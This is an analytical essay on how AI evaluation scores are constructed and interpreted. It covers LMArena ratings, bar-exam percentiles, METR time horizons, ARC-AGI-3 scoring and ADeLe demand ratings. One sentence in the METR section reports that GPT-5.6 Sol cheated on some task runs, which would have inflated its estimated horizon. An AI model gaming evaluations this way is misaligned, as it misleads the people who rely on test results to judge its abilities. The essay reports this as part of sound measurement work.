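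Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because the winner was probably lucky. Singh and colleagues simulated this and found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. They also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

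LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, and that Singh and colleagues chose this difference arbitrarily. LMArena calculates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap.

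The operators seem to be right about the copies. A 17-point gap means a predicted win rate of 52.4%, and identical models should differ by about this much when each score is uncertain by about 20 points. But several models' scores can fall within that uncertainty, so luck can still decide their order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing two carefully chosen votes out of 57,477 was enough to change the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another.

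The other benefit of private testing comes from real differences between variants, so new votes do not remove it. A provider that tests 27 variants can find the one Arena voters like most. LMArena considers this good because, in its view, a benchmark should help people find the best model. That is reasonable if "best" means best liked by these voters, but less reasonable if readers treat the rating as a measure of general ability.

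A similar disagreement concerns training on Arena data. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its contests. The version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but scored slightly lower on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. LMArena replies that the experiment does not show a gain on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. This is correct, but ArenaHard rankings closely match the Arena's, so some gain on the Arena seems likely.

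The audit also found that LMArena sampled models very unevenly. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This can affect the ratings themselves because the Bradley–Terry equation doesn't hold exactly. If it did, showing some models more often would mainly make their ratings more precise.

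Removing models can also distort the rankings. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had, without any announcement, almost stopped appearing, while the official list of retired models had 47. They also simulated contests among four models on two kinds of task, with the mix shifting from the first kind to the second. Model D lost to model B 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the order of the models because its old results stayed in the data and it could not add new ones.

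In the extreme case, removals could split the leaderboard into two groups of models with no contests between them. Adding 1,000 points to every score in one group would then not contradict any vote. LMArena has promised to mark retired models clearly. If a provider had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena said it would label scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

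### When winning is the point

All these objections assume that people want a rating to reflect something besides winning, but for a contest, winning may be all they want it to reflect. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that being good at a game is almost the same thing as being likely to win it. Chess players differ in calculation, intuition and knowledge of openings, but what counts is who beats whom. Bradley–Terry strengths are then a natural scale, because doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating each opponent, and a strength of zero means always losing. Likewise, a company that wants the chatbot its customers will prefer has good reason to care about preference votes from people like its customers.

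Even in games, though, the size of a rating gap depends partly on the rules. Suppose one player beats another in 60% of single games, a gap of about 70 Elo points. If they play best-of-five matches instead, with no change in how well either plays, the same player wins about 68% of them, and the gap becomes about 133 points.

Chess engines are the essay's main counterexample. The best ones would not lose to a human in millions of games, so if humans never drew either, their results against engines would set no upper limit on the rating gap. Yet few people would say that engines play millions of times better. Engines find moves that no human would, but they win so consistently mostly because players lose only when they make a clear mistake, and engines don't make them.

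For the same reason, top engines nearly always draw against each other from the normal starting position. Tournament organizers therefore start them from positions where one side already has an advantage, to find out which engine is better at using or surviving it. Two engines that would score almost the same from the normal position can then end up with clearly different scores.

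## Scores expressed through human performance

Some scores compare a model with people directly, unlike percentages and head-to-head ratings. A percentile on a professional exam places a model among human candidates, a time horizon expresses what it can do in hours of human work, and an ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many moves people needed in the same games. Each score uses human results differently, so choosing different people would not affect them all in the same way.

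### Norms and criteria

In 1963 the psychologist Robert Glaser distinguished two ways of interpreting a test result. A norm-referenced score is a person's position in a group, so someone at the 90th percentile did better than about 90% of the group. A criterion-referenced score compares the result with a fixed standard, such as the list of manoeuvres in a driving test. A learner who can do all of them passes, however well other learners drive.

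A model's percentile and whether it beats the median human both depend on the reference population. A fixed standard, such as a driving test, depends on people only because someone has to write it, usually with human abilities in mind, since a test that nobody could pass would be useless.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a result around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. The score behind this claim was 297, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, compared GPT-4's result with several groups of candidates:

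| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | near the 90th percentile | – |
| July candidates | below the 69th | about the 48th |
| First-time candidates | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th |

Many February candidates are retaking the bar exam after failing it in July, and they score much lower than candidates in general. GPT-4 therefore looked better compared with February candidates than it would have compared with almost any other group.

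VnExpress reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject the lower ranking. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that the most accurate comparison is with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. That seems right, although the figure for first-time candidates rests on statistical assumptions. All four rows could be correct because they describe different groups, and the mistake was to quote a percentile without naming the group.

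The score is 297 in every row. That is above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam, regardless of who else takes it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, uses people to measure the length of tasks rather than as a comparison group. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half of the time, which is called the model's 50% time horizon.

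*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with about 170 tasks, mostly from software work. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take people seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

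The people timed were professionals with about five years of experience on average. They knew the field but had not seen the particular task before. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person took 30 minutes and another took two hours, the task counts as one hour long.

METR then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted this curve to the results:

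$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\log h - \log t]\big)$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and α sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of one hour and succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks, the curve predicts success on 20% of five-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. This would be a fairly typical slope, since Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%.

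The equation comes from item response theory, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. But METR takes the difficulties from human times instead of estimating them from the models' results, so it can calculate each model's horizon separately and needs no anchor models.

A model with a one-hour time horizon has a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks, but it mostly solves some of them every time and fails others every time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that repeated runs of the same AI on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Running a model again after a failure therefore often won't help.

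### If METR had timed other people

If METR had timed people who were twice as fast on every task, every *t* would be half as long, and so would every horizon, even though each model would still succeed and fail on the same tasks. The doubling time of horizons would not change, because each model's log *h* would fall by the same amount.

Now suppose the new people's times were *t*^0.8, with *t* in minutes. They would take just as long as the original people on one-minute tasks, but they would be more than three times as fast on eight-hour tasks. The same results would then give each model a horizon of *h*^0.8. The logarithm of the horizon would grow at 0.8 times the original rate, so the doubling time would be 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as long. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, which would become about 259 days:

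| | Original people | Twice as fast | Times of *t*^0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute task | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute |
| One-hour task | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Eight-hour task | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Horizon of a model at 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Doubling time | 207 days | 207 days | 259 days |

Real workers' times on the same task can differ by much more than a factor of two. When METR gave outside contractors some maintenance tasks from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the usual maintainers. AI agents' success rates were about what would be expected from the contractors' times and lower than expected from the maintainers' times. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, measured by the time a capable newcomer would need. Someone who already knew the code might need only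 6 to 22 minutes.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* predicts that using different workers would multiply all the times by a roughly constant factor, which would change the level but not the trend. The factor METR measured ranged from 5 to 18, which is not very constant, though METR used only a small set of tasks.

SWE-bench Verified gives another reason for doubt. Its time estimates are for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. When Kwa and colleagues used these estimates, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the doubling time is shorter partly because the estimates underestimate how long contractors take on the easiest tasks. This stretches the range of task lengths, whereas *t*^0.8 compresses it. The tasks also differed, so it is unclear how much of the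 gap comes from the time estimates.

Some analysts nevertheless call time horizons population-independent. They mean that adding a new model does not change the other models' values, unlike in Epoch AI's index. *General capability* counters that a task's duration depends on who does it, so a two-hour task could become a one-hour or a four-hour task with different workers. These claims are compatible because the first is about the population of models and the second is about the population of people. Kwa and colleagues themselves describe the time horizon as relative to a domain, a set of tasks, and the skill and context of the people timed.

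As long as METR keeps the same tasks and recorded times, the times serve only as labels for the tasks, and identical copies of a model have the same time horizon. But the claim that a model "can do work that takes a professional an hour" could become false without any change to the model if better tools made professionals twice as fast.

### When longer tasks are not harder

Human time is a good measure of difficulty only if the tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This is broadly true of METR's tasks, where the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success. It is less true elsewhere. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AIs fail at some simple spatial tasks but quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. Nguyen and Fithian cite later studies of video understanding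 and of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which human time predicted AI success poorly.

Even on METR's tasks, difficulty rises unevenly with human time. The standard method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve instead, and it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did.

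Nguyen and Fithian then left out the conversion into minutes and plotted each AI's estimated ability on METR's tasks. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line method, and closer to them than the corrected horizons were. They suggest that the straight-line method may have been estimating this ability all along. If so, minutes are a convenient way to express it, like the values 130 and 150 on Epoch AI's scale, but they are not an accurate guide to which tasks a model can do.

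### Missing times, new versions and cheating

Many tasks have no measured human time. In the original set, researchers estimated the lengths of 21 of the 169 tasks. METR's newer set has 228 tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of them use an expert's estimate because METR had no valid measurement, for instance because too few people succeeded. *Think Fast* (2026) describes the substitute times in METR's main collection of software tasks as forecasts by the people who created the tasks.

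The problem is worst for long tasks. Few of them have measured times, because they are expensive to time and people often fail them. In the original study, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks, but only 286 of 558 at the longer ones.

METR bases its task lengths only on successful human attempts, but counts a model's failures against it. *General capability* notes that the people METR timed would themselves have a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, and that this does not make a model with a much longer horizon ten times as good as a software engineer.

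A model's horizon can change when METR revises its methods. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. In March, METR corrected a modelling choice that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *General capability* gives the later figure of 293 minutes.

The essay also describes an odd result for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon is 719 minutes. Changing all its failures on short tasks to successes lowers the horizon by about a quarter, even though the model's record is better. Those failures had made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The drop is a fault of fitting one simple curve to the whole range of tasks, and is not evidence of what Opus 4.6 can do on long tasks.

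Scoring rules can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours under a third scoring rule. The two higher estimates require extrapolating far beyond METR's longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours.

*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting how long tasks take people instead of timing people on every new benchmark. The method estimates each task's difficulty from models' results, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into predicted times for the rest. This would be much cheaper, but a task's predicted "human time" would depend partly on which models had tried it.

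### Human players in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 counts actions instead of time. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level of a game with a human baseline. *VISTA* (2026) writes out the official rule for a level that the AI finishes:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI takes, and *h* is roughly the median number taken by people who finished the level on their first time playing. If *h* is 10, an AI that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero.

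Later levels count for more, with level 5 having five times the weight of level 1. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI finished, so an AI that finishes only the first three of five levels can get at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, however efficiently it plays. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only actions in the game count, so an AI can compute for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

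An ARC-AGI-3 score combines which levels a model finished with how efficiently it finished them, so it is not the share of games the model solved. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. A model could get that score by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline number of actions but finishing only 62.7% of the levels by weight. The score alone does not distinguish these cases.

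Because the rule squares the ratio, the score is sensitive to the choice of human players. If *h* were 12 instead of 10, an AI that took 100 actions would score 1.44% instead of 1%. In ARC Prize's March 2026 paper, the best score at launch was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview; in the April revision, it was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the baseline by the same proportion on every level could not have changed which model came first, unless scores on some levels had reached the 115% cap.

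*Witness* (2026) uses the same formula for its own puzzle games, but its human baseline is the average number of actions taken by team members who had not seen the rules. It also reports a version in which *h* is the smallest number of actions that solves the level. If the smallest number is 5, the human baseline is 10 and an AI takes 20 actions, the AI scores 25% against the human baseline and 6.25% against the optimum.

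The optimum does not depend on how well anyone plays, but it is an unreasonable target for a first attempt because a player who does not know the rules must use some actions to learn them. A human baseline is a good choice because it allows for this exploration. However, it does not show that people and models learn in the same way. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that such comparisons give useful evidence about efficiency but leave the underlying capability unresolved.

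### Tests designed for people

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a language model a psychological test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot was dead.

Test designers choose and calibrate their questions using a particular group of people. A bar exam, for example, does not have to test everything a lawyer needs, because people who know enough law to pass usually have other relevant skills. A model that passes may lack those skills. Few people who could pass a bar exam would need to be tested on whether inventing a case is acceptable, but Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI had generated.

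A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same amount of a trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. One simple model of an answer is

$$X = a + \lambda\,\xi + \varepsilon$$

where ξ is the trait, λ is how strongly the answer depends on it, *a* is a constant and ε is everything else. If λ differs between people and language models, the same total score can mean different things in the two groups.

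Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality test question that asks people whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things, which is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the question's factor loading (λ) was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers (0.60 squared). In 100 runs of GPT-4, λ was 0.25, and the trait explained about 6%.

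This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figure describes differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figure describes random variation between runs of one model. If we asked one very consistent person the same question 100 times, a stable trait would explain little of the variation in that person's answers either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. A better test would use many different models, but they also point out that nobody has established what a representative sample of models is.

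The warning about averages is more convincing. On this test's scale from 1 to 5, human averages for the various traits are between 2.89 and 3.66. A program that answers 4 to everything gets a 4 for "is talkative" but a 2 for "is quiet", which is scored in reverse. Its average is 3, which is within the human range even though the program ignored the questions.

We can still use human tests to find out whether a model can answer the questions in them. GPT-4's score of 297 is evidence of how well it answers bar exam questions, but much weaker evidence of how well it would do as a lawyer.

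### Putting people on the Epoch scale

The independent team that reworked the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026 also tried to place people on it. They added nine human groups, ranging from average people to committees of experts, as test-takers and estimated each group's ability the same way they did for the models.

A single scale did not work well for comparing people and models. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A scale that gives each test-taker only one ability score cannot make the puzzles easier than the science questions for people but harder for models. Fitting one scale therefore required leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

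They then gave each test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has its own weights for these abilities, and the expected score is

$$\text{expected score} = g + (1 - g)\,\sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_k\theta_k - d\right)$$

where θ stands for the four abilities, *a* for the benchmark's weights, *d* for its difficulty and *g* for the score from guessing. The abilities are added together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did.

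The team named each ability after looking at the benchmarks that depended on it most:

- On "scientific knowledge and reasoning", the best models were above every human group. On one chemistry benchmark, experts in the field averaged 43%, while the best model scored 81%. The team thinks this partly reflects how much these tests reward broad recall.
- On "fluid intelligence", which mostly involves abstract puzzles, the best models had probably passed average people but not experts.
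- On "agentic capabilities", which involve long tasks, the best models were about level with skilled generalists.
- On "legacy QA", people came out ahead, but nobody had run the relevant older benchmarks on the newest models.

These results are from the end of August 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and they depend heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score. The calculation settled on one set of four abilities only after the team required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and assumed that each new model in a family would probably improve on the last. The finding that experts solve puzzles at least as well as average people therefore follows from the first of these assumptions.

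The calculation also gives each benchmark the same weights and difficulty for people as for models. This assumes measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues say researchers need to test first. With four abilities, people and models can have different profiles, which makes the assumption less implausible but does not test it.

Even with all these assumptions, the team's ten runs gave conflicting results about how people compare with models. The best models were above the average person on fluid intelligence in six runs and still below in the other four.

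## Scores defined by the demands of tasks

Researchers can estimate how hard a task is without testing AI models on it, either by timing people or by reading the task and judging what it requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rated thousands of benchmark items for 18 kinds of demand and used the ratings to give each model 18 ability scores. They call the rated collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". The work, which *Nature* published in April 2026, is the most developed attempt so far at ability scores that do not depend on which other models were tested.

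### Rating the items

Researchers usually infer abilities from patterns in the results of many test-takers. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, ADeLe instead starts from a list of abilities chosen in advance, and assumes that all cognitive tasks draw on a moderate number of shared abilities.

Eleven of the 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover things that make an item harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet. Volume reflects how long the item takes. For example, ten easy sums marked as a single item are harder to get right than one sum, but they don't require better arithmetic.

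Each scale has a written rubric that describes six levels and gives three example tasks for each. The rubric for knowledge of the natural sciences follows the stages of schooling:

| Level | Knowledge required |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Elementary school |
| 2 | Middle school |
| 3 | High school |
| 4 | Undergraduate |
| 5+ | Graduate or beyond |

Other rubrics rely more on their examples. For spatial reasoning, copying text without regard to its layout is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5.

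Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o use the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. The same item can be demanding on one scale and not on another. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for the marble might be level 4 for understanding other minds, but it is level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

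### From ratings to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on all the items. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, they plot its success rate against the level of natural science that the items require. An item at level 2 for natural science might also require level 5 logic, so failing it would reveal little about the model's knowledge of science. At each level, they therefore keep only items rated no higher on any other scale. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results and define the model's ability as the level where the curve crosses 50%.

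For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, this left about 3,800 items and gave an ability of 4.3. The model should get somewhat more than half of the undergraduate-level items right if they demand nothing else above level 4. It should do much better on high-school items and worse on graduate-level ones, where its actual success rate was below 40%.

A profile is the full list of a model's abilities. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model has more than enough of every ability except the second, where the item demands 4 and the model has only 2, so we should expect it to fail. Raising the second ability to 5 would probably help, but improving the third wouldn't.

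The real profiles differed in fairly sensible ways. Larger models mostly had higher knowledge scores. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on logical and quantitative reasoning and on picking out relevant information. More surprisingly, they also did better on understanding other minds, but this result is shaky because only about 300 items tested that ability.

### Agreement and prediction

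Five members of the research team rated 900 items, 50 for each rubric, to check whether people would assign similar levels. Three of them rated each item, and then they met to settle the larger disagreements. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random ratings would give. The raters' average agreement with one another was 0.83 before the meeting, and GPT-4o's agreement with their settled ratings was 0.86. Both figures are high, but the raters probably understood the rubrics better than outsiders would because they worked on the project.

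The more demanding test was prediction. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to predict success on an item from its 18 ratings and how hard it is to guess. They compared this with two methods that use the text of the question. One was a language model that they had fine-tuned to make these predictions, and the other used an average of numerical codes for the words. The table shows how often each method gives a higher chance of success to an item the model solved than to one it failed, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

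| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

These are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model, though training took 4 seconds on a laptop chip instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor. They did better on unfamiliar items, which matter more when deciding whether to use a model for something new. The predicted chances were also more accurate on new benchmarks, where they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for the fine-tuned model.

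Predictions for the strongest reasoning models were less reliable. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of items hard enough to make these models fail, and to benchmarks that cover different combinations of demands.

GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. One possible reason is that it rated items by how hard it found them itself, though the other two methods, which don't use its ratings, also predicted its results best on familiar tasks. Another is that the team had removed items on which two AI graders disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answer was right.

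The predictions are good evidence that the ratings capture much of what makes an item hard for a model. They are weaker evidence for the profiles, because the program learns from a model's successes and failures and never uses the model's 18 ability scores. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the measures predict about as well as all 19, so good predictions do not show that there are 18 separate abilities.

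### Benchmarks that measure something else

The ratings can also show what a benchmark demands before anyone runs a model on it. A test of logical reasoning should include items at many levels of logical demand and require little else. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks fail one of these conditions.

One set of questions from a civil service exam, for example, is supposed to test logical reasoning, but it also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a model could fail because of missing knowledge or poor reading comprehension. TimeQA and two other benchmarks of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of demand, so they can't distinguish between models whose abilities lie outside it.

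Desai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing how benchmarks rank models. Their method needs results from many models, while the demand ratings need none, so the two kinds of evidence are largely independent. This makes the shared conclusion more convincing.

### What other models cannot change

Llama's score of 4.3 depends on the model's own answers and on the ratings of the items. Testing a hundred new models would not change it, whereas new results can shift the scores of old models in Epoch AI's index. Zhou and colleagues call scores like Llama's "non-populational". Such scores make it easier to compare models from different years, because researchers don't have to rescore the older models each time a new one appears.

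The score also depends less on the mix of items than a percentage does. Llama got 62% of the natural-science items right. Adding 500 copies of each level-5 item to the test would lower that percentage to below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability score.

Zhou and colleagues describe ability as invariant to the mix of tasks, but this is true only if the items within each level stay alike. Suppose a model solves 80% of level-4 science items that demand nothing else, and 40% of those that also demand level 4 on every other scale. With equal numbers of each kind, it solves 60% of the level-4 items, so its curve crosses 50% somewhere above level 4. With four times as many of the second kind, it solves 48%, and the curve crosses 50% at about level 4 or just below, even though neither the model nor any item's science rating has changed.

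### Where the reference went

Although no AI models are needed to set the scale, people are. Zhou and colleagues define the knowledge levels by stages of schooling, and volume by the logarithm of the time that a fully competent person would need. They also use a rule of thumb for all the scales, which is that roughly one person in 10^(*l*−1) can solve an item at level *l*. This means one person in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. (Their more exact definition asks whether a random sample of 10^*l* people would almost always include someone who succeeds. It implies about 3 in 1,000 at level 3, so the two versions differ by a factor of about three.)

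Suppose that all high schools began to teach what is now undergraduate chemistry. Llama would give the same answers, and under the existing ratings its ability would still be 4.3. But if GPT-4o rated the questions again under the new curriculum, many would drop from level 4 to level 3, and Llama's score would drop too. If "level 4" means the kind of task that the rubric picks out now, every copy of Llama has the same score whatever schools teach. But if it means whatever undergraduates learn at the time, the score can change while the model stays the same, just as Shoemaker's key can stop opening his front door.

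Under the first reading, people help define the scale but are not part of what the score describes. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, make a similar comparison with horsepower. Although the unit was defined by reference to horses, an engine's horsepower would not fall if horses became stronger.

But here people supply the unit and also affect how far apart models score. A different school system or rater might place only the hardest items a level higher. The strongest models would then score higher, while models with abilities near 2 would keep roughly the same scores. Similarly, timing different workers could change the trend in METR's time horizons.

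Using GPT-4o as the rater doesn't make the score a relation to GPT-4o, any more than weighing flour makes its mass a relation to the balance. But we can check a balance against other evidence about mass, whereas Zhou and colleagues say that the demand levels have no ground truth and that human ratings are not a gold standard either. A realist can reply that the ratings predict success on new tasks, so they must reflect something about the items. An operationalist can say that a level is whatever this rubric and this rater assign.

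Zhou and colleagues also claim that the levels form a ratio scale, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. The zero point is plausible, since some tasks require no spatial reasoning. The doubling is harder to defend. They interpret it to mean that doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success, but this doesn't hold if the probability of success follows an ordinary S-curve in the demand level. For a model with an ability of 4 and a slope of 1, the log-odds are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4.

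### Tying the levels to everyone alive

Romero and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ADeLe, wanted to make its human reference explicit. They object that claims of "human-level" AI usually rest on small, easily recruited groups, such as students or online workers, often from rich Western countries. A population of AI models would be an even worse reference, because it changes quickly. They also point out that scales built from separate rubrics are not automatically comparable, so level 3 in logic might be much rarer among people than level 3 in everyday knowledge. They want each level to correspond to the share of the world's population that would succeed.

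Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world, so they estimate the results:

1. They collect questions with known human success rates from public sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS.
2. A language model rates the questions using the ADeLe rubrics.
3. A language model receives each question, the success rate of the people who took it, and descriptions of those people and of the world population. It then estimates the success rate for the whole world, allowing for things like age, access to education and how much people forget after leaving school.
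4. They convert the estimated rate *p* into a level with this formula:

$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

The base *B* controls how much rarer success becomes with each level. If 1% of people could answer a question, its level is 2 with a base of 10, but about 2.9 with a base of 5. The original rule of thumb used 10 for every scale, but Romero and colleagues estimate a separate base for each. After this adjustment, they find current AI models are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

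To test the method, they had the language model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as people of one age. They report that the best prompts gave small errors and mostly preserved the order of the questions. But this checks the method only on people who took the tests. Extending it to everyone else is a much larger step, since PISA and TIMSS test school pupils, while most people are adults, many of whom left school long ago or hardly attended.

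Small errors in the estimated success rate can also change the level substantially, because the scale is logarithmic. With a base of 10, estimating a true rate of 50% as 52% changes the level by less than 0.02. Estimating a true rate of 1% as 3% is also an error of two percentage points, but it lowers the level from 2 to about 1.5. The highest levels are therefore the least certain, and they matter most for comparing strong models with people.

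Other analysts who used the same test data judged the extrapolation too fragile to rely on. They instead compared models with the 13- and 14-year-olds who had taken 183 of the TIMSS questions. Their comparison used an imagined student who gets a question right whenever at least 20% of real students did, which roughly represents the top fifth. The best models overtook this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of abilities the analysts could compare. Real students are less consistent than this and sometimes miss easy questions, but the success rates come from people who took the test.

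Specifying a date also matters more when the levels are calibrated to the world population. If better schooling raised the share of people who can answer a question from 1% to 10%, the question's level would fall from 2 to 1 with a base of 10. A model's ability on that scale could fall too, even though its answers were the same. Fixing the reference as the world population of 2026 would prevent this, just as fixing the rubric's current meaning does for the original scale. In either case, adding another AI model to the comparison would not change the other models' scores.

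### Uneven abilities and very hard items

Keeping only items where one demand is at least as high as the others doesn't fully separate the abilities. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in mathematics and other formal sciences but only 1 in natural science, and it fails an item that demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science. It probably failed because of the natural-science demand, but the item counts as a level-4 failure in formal science and doesn't count towards the natural-science curve. The model's score for formal science will therefore be too low.

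A model can also use one ability to make up for another. An item might require the distance between two remote villages and supply documents from which a careful reader could calculate it. The item would be rated as demanding attention and quantitative reasoning, but a model that could recall the distance could answer without either. The simple reading of a profile assumes that a model must meet each demand separately, while the four-ability reworking of Epoch AI's index assumes that a strong ability can offset a weak one. Neither assumption is likely to hold for every task.

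The prediction program partly answers these objections, because it uses all of an item's ratings at once and can learn which combinations make failure more likely. Zhou and colleagues also want future versions to include more items that make only a few demands. But the program does not correct the abilities in the profile, which people would quote as a model's scores.

The strongest models raise a further problem, because the ratings stop at 5 and any ability well above 5 comes from extending the curve beyond the items. Suppose a model solves 80% of level-5 items and 90% of level-4 items. A curve through these two points gives an ability of 6.7. If the model instead solved 87% of the level-4 items, the curve would be flatter and the ability would be 7.7, a whole level higher for doing slightly worse on easier items. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point of zero success at level 20 to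 every fit, but this would hardly change either result because both curves are already close to zero there.

In the comparison with students, at least one model had passed level 5 on every group of abilities. The data did not include any Claude models.

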